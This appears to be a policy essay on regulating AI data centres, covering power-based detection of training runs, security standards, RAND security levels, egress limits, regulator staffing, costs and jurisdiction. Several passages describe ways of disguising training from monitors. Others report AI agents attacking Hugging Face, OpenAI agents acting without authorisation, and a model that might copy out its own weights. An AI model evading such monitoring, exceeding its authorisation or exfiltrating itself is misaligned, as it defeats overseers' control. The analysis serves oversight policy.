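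Another weakness is that the machines' owner controls the software that reads the counters and could replace the readings with harmless ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the cables that power the chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of one NVIDIA H200 while it ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a dip in the chip's power when the software updated the model's numbers.

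Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded four ways of disguising training as inference. Each made training 28–69% slower. An improved detector caught three of them at least 99% of the time. The hardest to spot adjusted only a small part of the model and hid the brief updates among long stretches of inference. The detector caught 48–88% of these cases until they added a rule that looked for the dip, which raised the rate to at least 98%.

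A regulator would much rather put a single meter on the cable entering a data centre than a probe on each of 100,000 chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether such a meter could detect training. They looked for the once-a-second rhythm that training produces in power use, with a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. The technique detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so ordinary billing data would not be enough.

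Only one of the eight methods of hiding a training run defeated the detector often. The operator greatly varies how much work the chips do from step to step, which breaks up the rhythm. The most effective version hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of such runs within a day. A small model trained this way also needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality, although nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for frontier models.

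These readings all came from a simulation, because data centre companies keep their own measurements private. The simulated training follows published descriptions of real power use, but Kimpson and colleagues had to construct the inference pattern and have not checked it against a real site. Large batches of inference might produce a rhythm similar to that of training, and an honest company could be wrongly suspected as a result. Batteries could also smooth out the rhythm completely, and a data centre might install them for a legitimate reason, since sudden swings in demand are bad for the grid.

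The results are most useful to a regulator when a site is not supposed to do any training, because a training rhythm in its power use is then enough to justify a visit. But many sites will have permission to train small models, and the meter can't reliably show whether a run is large enough to break the rules.

These sensors create their own privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of models and even users' text. A very fast probe on a chip could therefore be effective for spying as well as monitoring, so regulators would have to control access to its recordings.

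### Splitting a training run across sites

A developer could stay below a size threshold by splitting training across several sites. This used to be impractical, because chips normally exchange results after every step and long-distance connections are slow. Newer methods let each site work alone for many steps before the sites combine their results, though this makes training somewhat less efficient.

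Suppose Tern's developer owns ten sites of 9 megawatts each, in different towns. Together they have about 64,000 chips and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 45 days, or 56 days if splitting the work between sites reduced their speed by a fifth. Each site would be below Britain's 10-megawatt threshold for data centres that serve only their owner. A rule that added up all the data centre capacity a company owns or rents would cover this developer, which is an argument for applying the threshold to companies rather than individual sites.

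A meter may still detect a training run split across several sites, because the chips at each site work in steps, which should give each building's power use its own rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari note that catching a customer who divides a run among cloud providers depends on each provider recognising training on its own machines. Their classifier detected at least 99.6% of the disguised runs that used several chips, but they tested it on machines with up to eight chips each, not across separate data centres. The regulator would also need many more meters, in buildings it currently has no reason to visit.

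### Harm without a training run

Detecting every training run would not reveal the most worrying use of a finished model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were performing inference, and METR found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating with one another. If eight chips can run one copy of a model and each copy can serve 100 agents at once, those 1,200 agents would need 12 copies, or 96 chips. The chips would draw about 134 kilowatts, less than a seventh of Britain's lower threshold. The detectors would correctly classify the work as inference and raise no alarm.

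A larger site that runs agents is a greater concern because it can run more of them. On the same assumptions, 10 megawatts could support nearly 90,000 agents. Capacity is therefore some guide to how much damage a misbehaving service could do, though not to whether it will misbehave.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. The model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which is inference, and between attempts the software updates the model's weights. The power readings may look a lot like those from the disguised workloads that Gargiulo and Kulp invented, in which short bursts of training interrupt long periods of inference. A developer could therefore evade a simple detector unintentionally during this stage of training, which Kaplan says can add a great deal of ability.

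### Asking what a site is for

The remaining option is to choose sites by their purpose or their customers. In November 2026, a panel appointed by California's governor recommended a similar approach for developers. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, because some experts think such automation makes the systems more dangerous. Disclosure addresses that concern more directly than any limit on size. But agents that design new models and agents that write accounting software would look much the same on a power meter, so the state would depend largely on what developers told it.

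For essential services, a rule based on who a data centre's customers are works well. A site that serves half a country's hospitals would qualify even if it had only a few hundred chips. The hospitals that use Tern want it to keep running and have no reason to hide that they depend on it. Australia already asks customers for this kind of information.

With dangerous AI, the developer knows most about what a site is doing and may have the most reason to hide it. Physical measurements can help check the developer's account. If a developer declares that a site only serves users, but the power meter shows a pattern typical of training for a week, inspectors have good grounds to ask why. If the meter shows no such pattern, they can be fairly confident that no ordinary training run is under way, but they still won't know what the AI agents running there are doing.

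## Whether securing a data centre makes the AI inside it safer

Rules on data centre security may make AI safer, because a thief who copies a dangerous model can run it without the developer's safeguards. They do much less about a model that nobody has stolen or tampered with, since power meters and guards can't show what an AI agent is doing.

### Threats to an AI system and threats by it

A fire at Tern's data centre is a threat to the AI system, but if Tern wrongly ranks an urgent message last, the system is a threat to somebody else.

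An attack on an AI system can lead to harm to other people. Somebody who corrupts Tern's training might cause it to misjudge patients, and somebody who steals its weights might use it for fraud. Better security would prevent the harm in both cases, but it would make no difference if Tern misjudged patients because its developer had trained it badly.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 experts, acknowledges this limit. It calls for a security standard for AI data centres, but covers only how companies plan, build and run them. It leaves out decisions about developing and deploying the models, though it describes these as important too.

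### Five cases at one site

Suppose Tern's 30-megawatt site comes under a fairly strict critical infrastructure law. The operator must guard the building, vet its staff, keep backup power, protect the control systems for doors and cooling, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A government agency advises the operator and leads the response to an attack. The table shows how much this would probably help.

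| Case | Would the law prevent it? | Would anyone detect it because of the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone strike | No, but it would speed up recovery | Everyone would know anyway |
| Theft of weights | Sometimes, but not reliably if the thief is a foreign state | Only if someone is watching outgoing traffic |
| Sabotage of training | Only some tampering on the site | Rarely |
| Harmful use by a paying customer | No | No |
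| A model acting beyond its instructions | No | Only if the law also covers what programs do inside the network |

Data centre operators have no air defences, so the law could not stop a drone strike like Iran's in March. It would help afterwards, because the agency leading the response could help the hospitals switch to a second data centre. But that data centre would need its own copy of Tern's weights, which would create another place they could be stolen from.

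Theft of a model's weights is harder to prevent with rules for the building. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways in which attackers might get at the weights, only seven of which involve unauthorised physical access. The rest range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, and physical security does not make up for poor digital security, such as weak passwords.

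Critical infrastructure also has a poor record of keeping out foreign states. RAND cites an American intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt such infrastructure, and concludes that the sectors' requirements and resources are not enough to keep these attackers out consistently. The law might well stop an ordinary criminal from stealing Tern, but it would be weak protection against an intelligence service.

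Better security would nevertheless do most for AI safety by preventing the theft of models. A developer can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close a customer's account, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. The thief also avoids the cost of training, and RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). By then, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time had leaked, and its developer could not get it back.

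Sabotage is easy to miss because the computers may keep working normally. Suppose someone adds false medical records to Tern's training data so that Tern gives low priority to patients who take a certain drug. Training finishes on time and the data centre operator has nothing to report. The false records may have entered the data months earlier, at another company. Locks and access controls might help if the saboteur instead had to enter the site to alter a checkpoint.

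A model's training can also go wrong without sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson describe "silent data corruption", in which a defective chip makes calculation errors without reporting them. Many such chips pass the manufacturers' tests.

A paying customer who uses a model to plan a fraud has a valid account and doesn't need to break in. The company that runs the AI gateway may notice the misuse if somebody checks its records, but duties on the building operator would not make anyone check them.

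In the last case, a model acts beyond its instructions from inside the data centre. Guo and Tomlinson write that autonomous agents are now "insiders" too, like employees who might abuse their access. OpenAI agents acted without authorisation on the company's research computers in July 2026, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #195" (November 2026).

Guards, generators and vetted staff would not affect an event like that. Limits on which computers an agent can reach would help, as would records that somebody reads. But the developer decides what its agents may do, and a critical infrastructure law that regulates only the data centre's operator would not cover those decisions. Even a broader law might not require anyone to report the event unless it treated a company's own software as a possible source of intrusion.

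### What ordinary security standards lack

Many companies already follow general security standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examined how well the most widely used ones suit a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. These included NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its AI Risk Management Framework and two of its catalogues of security controls, SP 800-53 and SP 800-171. The paper also covered the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the auditing standard SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls.

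The study found that these standards work well in ordinary data centres and that much of their content still applies to AI. But nobody wrote them for AI training, and it identifies six gaps:

- **Internal traffic.** Companies usually inspect data as it enters or leaves their network. In a training cluster, enormous amounts of data pass between the chips, where there may be nowhere to inspect it.
- **Management systems.** Staff use a separate set of controls to restart and update servers remotely. An intruder who takes over those controls could affect the whole cluster.
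- **Suppliers.** So few companies make AI hardware that buyers have little power to demand better security.
- **Checkpoints.** The standards say too little about protecting these copies of an unfinished model, which a thief can carry away.
- **Detection and response.** Ordinary monitoring may be too slow for the amount of data involved. Pausing a training run to investigate also wastes expensive computing time, so a developer may be reluctant to do it.
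- **Physical signals.** Equipment gives off electrical and other signals that a well-equipped spy can use. Outside classified sites, the standards rarely require enough protection against this.

The Foundation for American Innovation would start with the strictest set of controls in SP 800-53 and add requirements for AI. That seems sensible, since outdated software is a security risk whatever the chips are computing. The foundation also wants an agreed list of AI security incidents, so that companies can prepare for them. Its examples are the theft of weights, the poisoning of checkpoints and the manipulation of training data. All three are attacks on a model, so a company could prepare for them and still have no plan for an agent that exceeds its instructions.

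NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, five months later. It starts from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and divides an AI data centre's computing environment into four zones:

1. The computing zone contains the accelerators that train and run models, and the fast networks between them.
2. The data storage zone holds training data and other files that the models use or produce.
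3. The access zone connects users, administrators and outside sources of data to the system. It usually includes the AI gateway.
4. The management zone contains the tools that staff use to configure the system, monitor it and investigate suspicious activity.

The division is useful because an attack can begin in one zone and do damage in another. For example, an attacker may send a request through the access zone to extract private information from a model in the computing zone.

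The draft covers theft, poisoned data and dishonest employees, as well as less familiar threats. Attackers can send requests that need so much computing that other users can't get an answer. Customers who share a chip may find traces of each other's data in its memory. An attack on firmware, the software built into hardware, can survive even if staff wipe the machine and reinstall everything else. Developers who train one model across several sites have to protect the connections between those sites. Developers also depend on software written by strangers. In December 2022, attackers used a malicious add-on to target PyTorch, a popular tool for building AI models.

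Sharing a data centre creates what Guo and Tomlinson call a three-way "trust dilemma". The hospital wants to keep its patients' messages private, Tern's developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the operator wants protection from malicious software either might bring in. Confidential computing would help the hospital and the developer but make it harder for the operator to check for such software.

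Several of the draft's recommendations are good general practice, such as closer monitoring and planning for hardware failures. The draft recommends "zero trust", which means checking every user, device and program each time it requests access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. This could restrain an AI agent as well as a human intruder, if the developer gives the agent narrow permissions. The draft also recommends designing for security from the start.

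The draft also recommends requiring a person's approval for critical actions, including putting a new model into service. This comes closest to AI safety, because it could stop staff from releasing the wrong version by accident. But the draft doesn't set tests that the model must pass first. If the developer's tests had missed Tern's problem with heart attacks, the person approving it would have no reason to refuse.

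NIST's draft leaves out the building, its power and cooling, the supply chain and staff, all of which NIST plans to cover in related work. Britain's Bill would make data centre operators responsible for many of these. A regulator could combine the two approaches, with separate rules for the building and the computers, but it would have to decide which company is responsible for each.

The omitted parts also affect the security of the computers. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) proposes six layers of security, including physical access and geopolitics as well as hardware and software. One of its examples is a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centres. An attacker may find it easier to start with such a supplier than with the data centre itself.

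### RAND's five security levels

A government can't use advice on good practice to measure how secure a particular site is. RAND's study of the theft of model weights, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, suggests measuring security by which attackers a system could probably stop. The study sets out security levels (SLs), each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
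|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attacks | Guarded data centres, weights kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
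| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on an isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND thought in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. It also reported that experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. They agreed much more about SL1 and SL2.

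Leading AI companies seem to be around SL3. In her talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimates that most of them are between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She relies on her own estimate because the companies don't publish their levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts them broadly at SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights, but the breach is a reason to doubt that SL3 controls always work.

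If these estimates are right, companies can expect to stop many criminals but not a determined state. Anthropic aims to make most of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, and says the world's best-resourced attackers may one day target it. Some measures take even longer because they affect how a company builds a data centre or buys its hardware. IAPS points out that including security in the original design is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

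The levels measure only protection against theft. RAND deliberately leaves out the poisoning of training data and the misuse of legitimate access to a model, so a company could reach SL5 and still sell Tern to a fraudster. But several of the measures would help with other problems. Regular checks for unexpected changes to the system might expose a saboteur, and controls on insiders might restrain an AI agent.

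### Slowing a theft down

A limit on outgoing data shows how a data centre's design can protect a model. Suppose Tern's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A thief who can use a connection of 10 gigabits per second needs less than half an hour to copy them:

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

If the site's hardware limits all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than two weeks:

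1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1,600,000 seconds ≈ 18.5 days

IAPS considers model weights unusually easy to defend because they are so large. An engineer can remember a training method and describe it to a competitor, but nobody can memorise 2 terabytes of weights. The limit on data leaving the data centre has to be in hardware because an intruder who controlled the software could remove it.

The limit would hardly affect the hospitals. If Tern's ranking of each message takes 100 bytes, a 10-megabit connection can carry 12,500 rankings a second. A popular chatbot needs far more bandwidth. If a million people are using one at the same time and each receives 300 characters of text a second, the site must send out 2.4 gigabits per second. A thief who could use all of that bandwidth could copy the weights in under two hours, and one who could use only 1% of it could copy them in about eight days.

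This may partly explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect customers, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use. Both could be right about different sites. A training cluster needs to send out little data, so a strict limit makes sense there. It makes less sense for a large public service, especially one that produces video.

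A limit also needs someone to watch the traffic. IAPS says that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in important American networks for months or even years. A thief with that much time could wait 18.5 days. The limit also would not stop a technician from walking out with a disk, or a customer from training a rival model on Tern's answers.

A limit on how much data can leave a data centre would slow down a model that tried to copy its weights to another computer. It would do little to stop a model from attacking other companies, because the commands for an attack can be very short. To prevent such attacks, the developer would have to restrict which outside computers the model could contact.

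### Which standards bind anyone

None of these documents creates a general duty for private AI data centres. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The NIST draft is voluntary for private companies, and NIST was accepting comments on it until 25 September 2026. In the EU, Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires some developers to protect their models' physical infrastructure, but it doesn't say which security standard they must meet.

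NIST's advice can become compulsory through government contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that contractors already have to follow SP 800-53 under federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP. They could also have to follow the new guidance once NIST finishes it. This gives the government real influence over companies that want its business, but a developer could avoid the requirements by training its models in a data centre that does no federal work.

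Companies' voluntary commitments are easier to change. Anthropic's original safety policy, from September 2023, tied protection against weight theft to a model's capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its former commitments, including reaching one of RAND's security levels, make sense only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. That concern is reasonable, but it is also a good argument for a law that would apply to Anthropic and its competitors.

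The United States had a binding law on data centre security, but it covered only the government's own systems, not a developer's private training cluster. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 told the White House budget office to set minimum requirements for cybersecurity, resilience and availability, and the office issued five in January 2025. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* reports that they applied to data centres that agencies ran themselves and, as contracts came up for renewal, to those that contractors ran for them.

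The requirements expired on 30 September 2026, and the law behind them expired a day later. GAO's *Federal Data Centers*, a November report by Congress's auditors, found that none of the 21 agencies with data centres had fully met every requirement by August. Only four had fully met the requirement on information and physical security, and the other 17 had partly met it. Two had fully met the requirement on availability. Many agencies could not show that they had a process for deciding how long their data centres could safely be out of action.

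GAO asked Congress to renew or replace the law, partly because AI has increased demand for computing since 2023. It made no recommendations to the agencies because they no longer had any requirements to meet. Straight Arrow News had reported in June that Congress was not working on a replacement. The lapse removed a reason for agencies to keep checking their alarms, though it did not switch any off. The audit suggests that a binding rule may take years to change practices at a data centre, even one the government owns.

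### What duties on a site could add

A law could make developers responsible for all of this. Tern's developer chooses who can use the weights, and it would lose a lot of money if someone stole them. But IAPS argues that companies are likely to spend too little on security, because a theft would also harm national security and other companies. Duties on the data centre could help if they did something the developer can't do alone.

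One such duty would be to control the outgoing connection independently. The operator could install the hardware limit and agree to raise it only if both the developer and the operator's own security staff approved. A thief who had bribed an engineer at the developer, or an AI agent that had obtained the developer's passwords, would then also need help from the operator.

RAND's higher levels rely on this kind of independence. If each layer of security stopped nine attempts in ten and failed independently of the others, two layers would let through one attempt in 100 and four would let through one in 10,000. In practice, layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator who can switch them all off. Two companies with different staff and passwords are less likely to have a weakness in common, although they may both buy equipment from the same supplier.

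The operator or cloud provider could also keep network records that neither the developer's staff nor its AI agents could alter. These records would show which computers had communicated and how much data had passed between them. They would not prevent an incident like the one at OpenAI, but they would give investigators evidence that did not come from the developer.

A duty to report would make that evidence more useful. IAPS notes that most AI companies don't have to report security incidents to the government. OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no connection to a foreign government. That judgement may have been right, but an intelligence agency would have been better placed to make it. IAPS wants companies to share near misses as well.

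Site duties should differ according to what the site does. RAND's SL5 puts security so far ahead of availability that staff might not connect an outside device even to fix a serious fault. This may be reasonable at a site that trains unreleased models, but hospitals that depend on Tern need someone to fix the fault. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that companies could already build very secure sites for running finished models. These sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency services and trials, and most commercial services could not work under these restrictions.

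The case for separate site duties is weakest when the developer owns the data centre, because there is no second company to act as a check on it. The law could require a separate security team, but its members would still work for the developer. An outside auditor or a government inspector would be more independent. Either would need the technical skill to tell whether the limit on outgoing data was working and the records were complete.

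## Whether regulators can do the job, and what it costs

Few people can check whether a data centre's security works, and regulators have to compete for them with the companies that run data centres. Duties on data centres will achieve little if the responsible agency has nobody to enforce them.

### CISA's missing staff

In the United States the job would probably fall to CISA, which already leads nine of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. McKay (2026) reports in *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the agency has lost about a third of its staff under President Trump. Montgomery told Congress in April that, by CISA's own assessment, 40% of posts in key mission areas were vacant. He also cited press reports that CISA's division for working with industry had lost up to 95% of its staff.

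The White House wants a further cut in 2027. Montgomery puts it at $707 million, while McKay, citing the Congressional Research Service, says the proposed budget is $386 million below the 2025 level. Congress may refuse part of it, as it did when the administration asked for a cut of $495 million and Congress reduced it to about $300 million.

CISA was behind on its work before these cuts. It gave government auditors a new plan for the communications sector in September 2025 but doesn't seem to have published it. The auditors had complained in 2021 that CISA had never assessed whether its help to communications companies worked, and it still hadn't by April 2026. In August CISA stopped offering six types of free security assessment to infrastructure operators, saying the services were redundant.

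Under its October strategy, CISA aims to lead national cyber defence, direct resources to the infrastructure where they will help most, and prepare the country to keep essential functions going during an attack, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out*. Its plans include work on securing new technologies such as superintelligence, and better support for security advisers in its ten regional offices. Regional staff used to carry out the assessments that CISA dropped in August. CISA has 180 days to submit an implementation plan, so companies may not know until spring 2027 what help they can expect.

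Making AI data centres a separate sector would add to this workload. Supporters can reply that an agency gets money and staff only once it has the job. Montgomery makes a similar argument for space systems, which he says need designation to get the attention and support they deserve. He has a point, because officials can hardly ask Congress for data centre specialists if they aren't responsible for data centres. But he also asks for extra funding for NASA, his choice to lead the space sector, so he doesn't seem to expect the money to follow automatically. In the past, the money often hasn't followed. Congress expanded the lead agencies' duties about five years ago, and auditors found in 2023 that the agencies lacked the money to carry them out.

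Creating a new sector without new money might make the country less secure if CISA moved specialists from water to AI. A researcher told McKay about water companies with a dozen employees, one of whom looks after cyber security in his spare time. These companies need CISA's help much more than Tern's developer, which can hire its own experts.

### What Ofcom has to work with

Britain has a more dependable way to pay for regulation, because the Bill lets regulators recover their full costs from the companies they oversee, as Mondaq explains. In February the government amended the Bill to give Ofcom alone the data centre role, which was originally split between Ofcom and the Secretary of State. In Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, an MP asks whether Ofcom can find the resources.

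Ofcom had a budget of £227.6 million in 2025/26, including £72.6 million for online safety. Its accounts don't show a separate sum for data centres, although Ofcom says in its 2026/27 AI strategy that it is preparing for the new duties. Natalie Black, the Ofcom director responsible for infrastructure, told MPs she expected to add "10s" of staff to an existing telecoms security team, but couldn't give an exact number until secondary legislation settled the details (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witnesses*, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator that also oversees cloud providers' cyber security, had about 15 people on this work and expected to double that number.

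Lewis (2026) warned in *DSIT*, a parliamentary exchange, that regulators could receive their new duties before the resources to carry them out, because the funds become available only after the Bill passes. The government plans to phase in the duties, which should reduce this problem.

The impact assessment that the government gave the UK Parliament in November 2025 makes Ofcom's job look very small. It assumes that regulating a company costs £1,411 a year, and it counts 64 data centre operators:

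64 × £1,411 ≈ £90,000 a year

That might pay for one experienced specialist. If Ofcom hired 20 people at £75,000 each, including overheads, it would need £1.5 million, or about £23,000 per operator. The government based its lower figure on costs at the ICO, which has mostly regulated reactively until now. Even £23,000 is a small sum for most data centre operators, so Ofcom's main difficulty may be recruitment. Ian Hulme of the ICO told MPs that the regulators are "all fishing in the same pond" for skilled staff, and that the companies they regulate will be competing for the same people.

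The government also assumes that each data centre operator will report 16 incidents a year, which would give Ofcom 1,024 reports, or about four every working day. This estimate may be far too high, since companies in all the sectors under the existing regulations reported only 22 incidents in 2021. But if it is even roughly right, £90,000 would not pay for enough people to investigate the reports, let alone inspect any sites.

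### One attack, several regulators

Microsoft (2026) told MPs that the Bill could regulate the same infrastructure twice. A cloud provider already answers to the ICO for its cloud service, and might also have to answer to Ofcom for the data centres that run it. Microsoft wants the Bill to exclude any data centre that a company operates as infrastructure for another regulated digital service.

Microsoft is right that two regulators shouldn't separately collect the same facts. But the exclusion it proposes could move some of the country's largest data centres from Ofcom to the ICO's small team, which already oversees about 550 registered companies and would gain several hundred managed IT providers under the Bill. If selling access to a model online counts as cloud computing, the exclusion could also have the odd effect of exempting the data centre that runs the model from the data centre rules,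 but not one that only trains models for its owner. It would be simpler to keep both sets of duties and put one regulator in charge of inspecting each site.

Microsoft also wants to remove near misses from the reporting duty. It says a cloud provider that blocks millions of automated login attempts every day might have to report each one. The government could prevent this by defining "significant" sensibly in the secondary legislation. Microsoft's request to delete "any other impact" matters more for AI safety, because that phrase might cover AI attacks launched from a data centre. Microsoft argues that operators can't see the wider effects of what happens in their customers' systems. This is a good objection for a colocation company, but a weaker one for a company that runs the model itself.

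An AI company that owns its data centres could have to report to several more agencies. Suppose Tern's developer has trained a larger model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has annual revenue of $1 billion, and serves customers from its own sites in Leeds and an EU country. An intruder shuts down the cooling at both sites for six hours and copies the weights. The thief then uses the copy to attack a clinic, and patients are injured. The developer might owe all of these reports:

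| Law | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| British Bill, as a data centre operator | Ofcom and the NCSC | 24 and 72 hours |
| British Bill, if its service counts as cloud computing | The ICO and the NCSC | 24 and 72 hours |
| NIS2, if its service falls under the directive | The national authority | 24 and 72 hours, then about a month |
| EU AI Act, if the incident counts as serious | The European Commission | Without undue delay |
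| California's SB 53, once the theft has led to injury | The state's emergency services office | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |

Data protection law would require further reports if patients' messages leaked. If the attack also reached an American site, CIRCIA might require another once its final rule takes effect.

The British and EU infrastructure laws alone could require six reports in the first three days, all describing much the same break-in. Regulators could replace these with a shared form that gave the time of the attack, the sites and systems affected, and whether anyone had copied model weights. The developer could add a section on power and cooling for Ofcom, and one on the model's abilities and safeguards for AI regulators. In Britain the NCSC would be a natural recipient, since it already has to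 receive a copy of both reports.

Black told MPs that companies should be able to report an incident once, but that regulators hadn't yet worked out how. Current law makes it too difficult for regulators to share information, which the Bill is meant to fix. Microsoft would go further and have countries recognise one another's reports. That could work well for a cooling failure but would be harder for stolen model weights, because a government may not want half a dozen foreign agencies to hold an account of what the model can do.

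### What security rules cost

The government estimates that bringing data centres under the British Bill will cost £149 million over ten years, with a range of £118 million to £214 million. That is roughly £230,000 a year for each operator. Most of the money would pay for cyber security staff, and each operator would also spend a one-off £114,000 or so on physical security. The government counts incident reporting separately. On its assumptions, weekend cover and the reports themselves would add about £10,000 a year per operator.

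These sums would hardly affect a decision to build a $350 million site like Tern's. They matter more to small companies. Of 49 operators for which the government found staff numbers, 21 had fewer than 50 employees, although many belonged to larger groups.

The estimates rely heavily on a 2022 survey of companies under the existing regulations, and the secondary legislation could require much more. If Ofcom required a second cooling system, for example, £114,000 would cover little of the cost.

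To judge whether the rules are worth the money, the government calculated how many cyber attacks they would have to prevent. It divided the annual cost to managed IT providers and data centres, £120 million, by the average cost of an attack on a large company in the information sector, £1.1 million. The answer was 109 attacks a year among about 850 companies. The same method gives a rough figure for data centres alone:

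£14.9 million ÷ £1.1 million ≈ 14 attacks a year

That is about one attack a year for every five operators, which is a lot to expect rules to prevent. But the calculation leaves out harm to customers and accidental outages, such as the heatwave failures that hit London hospitals in 2022. If outages of all kinds cost the industry £2 billion a year, which is consistent with the government's rough estimate, the rules would pay for themselves by preventing less than 1% of that cost.

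The new regulations may not prevent even that much. The government acknowledges that it lacks the evidence to say how many incidents the 2018 regulations have prevented, so it can't put a value on what the new ones will achieve.

### Delay and relocation

Developers may worry more about delay than about compliance costs. If Tern's 20,000 chips could each earn $2 an hour in rent, opening the site a month late would cost nearly $29 million:

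20,000 × $2 × 24 × 30 = $28.8 million

This is almost a hundred times the yearly cost of the British duties. A rule requiring an inspector's approval before a site opened could therefore be expensive even if the inspection were free, particularly if the regulator had few inspectors.

In July 2025, Executive Order 14318 told US federal agencies to speed up the construction of large AI data centres by simplifying environmental reviews and permits and making federal land available. Critics can reasonably say that new duties on data centres would work against this aim. But the order addresses building permits, not cyber security or model testing, so it isn't evidence that AI safety rules have slowed anyone down.

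There is some evidence that other kinds of regulation set back data centre projects. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 projects outside the United States and found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays or cancellations, in 12% of them. The most common causes were political or regulatory problems and shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. In the Netherlands, where a quarter of projects had setbacks, environmental rules were a persistent problem.

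These figures don't show how many cancelled projects moved to another country, or whether security duties contributed to the cancellations. There is no good evidence that such duties drive data centres abroad. Mondaq reports that investors have committed £45 billion to British data centres since July 2024, although the government had already consulted on regulating them by then. The prospect of regulation evidently didn't deter every investor, but nobody knows how much they would have invested without it.

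If strict rules drive data centres abroad, those used to train models are likely to go first. A developer can train a model far from its users, whereas a hospital may need its AI service to keep patients' data in the country. The training sites are also the ones that supporters of compute governance most want to watch.

### Who can give orders to a foreign data centre

A government can regulate data centres on its own territory, and it may also be able to give orders to its own companies that run data centres abroad. To find out how much computing power the American government might reach in this way, Richardson and colleagues used an AI search tool to look for projects in 193 countries, checked the sources by hand, and recorded who ran each project where they could. Their list covers 123 countries up to the third quarter of 2024 and includes planned sites as well as finished ones. Few sources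 gave the number of chips, so Richardson and colleagues used the amount invested as a substitute for computing capacity.

American companies ran only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies ran 5% of the total by value, and companies from the host country another 11%. Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States:

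54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

The American government might therefore have some legal power over about three-quarters of the world's capacity. This figure is very rough. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment outside the United States, and if American companies ran all of those projects too, their share would be 84% instead of 48%. Public sources also miss many Chinese data centres, which would make the American share look too large.

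A legal claim doesn't guarantee control either. Richardson and colleagues point out that control also depends on whether the company cooperates and on any agreements with the host country. They count some colocation companies as operators, and these companies may be unable to stop a particular model.

A country that regulates only the sites on its soil can still make foreign operators follow its security rules, and the British duties will apply wherever the operator is based. But the country can't inspect a training cluster in Texas, even if its hospitals depend on the model trained there. The companies running its local data centres may also have to obey another government. Suppose an American cloud provider runs the Leeds site, and the US government orders the provider to stop serving Tern to foreigners, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. The hospitals would lose Tern even if the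 site met every British requirement. Ofcom could ask for a report, but it probably couldn't restore the service.

Insisting on domestic operators would only partly solve this. Every AI project whose chips Richardson and colleagues could identify used some American-designed ones, so American export controls might still apply. A government could instead require hospitals to have a second supplier, or negotiate limits on when the US government may cut off a service abroad. To influence how foreign developers train and test their models, it would have to regulate access to its market, as the EU does. This gives the EU considerable leverage, but developers might choose not to sell in a small country that did the same.
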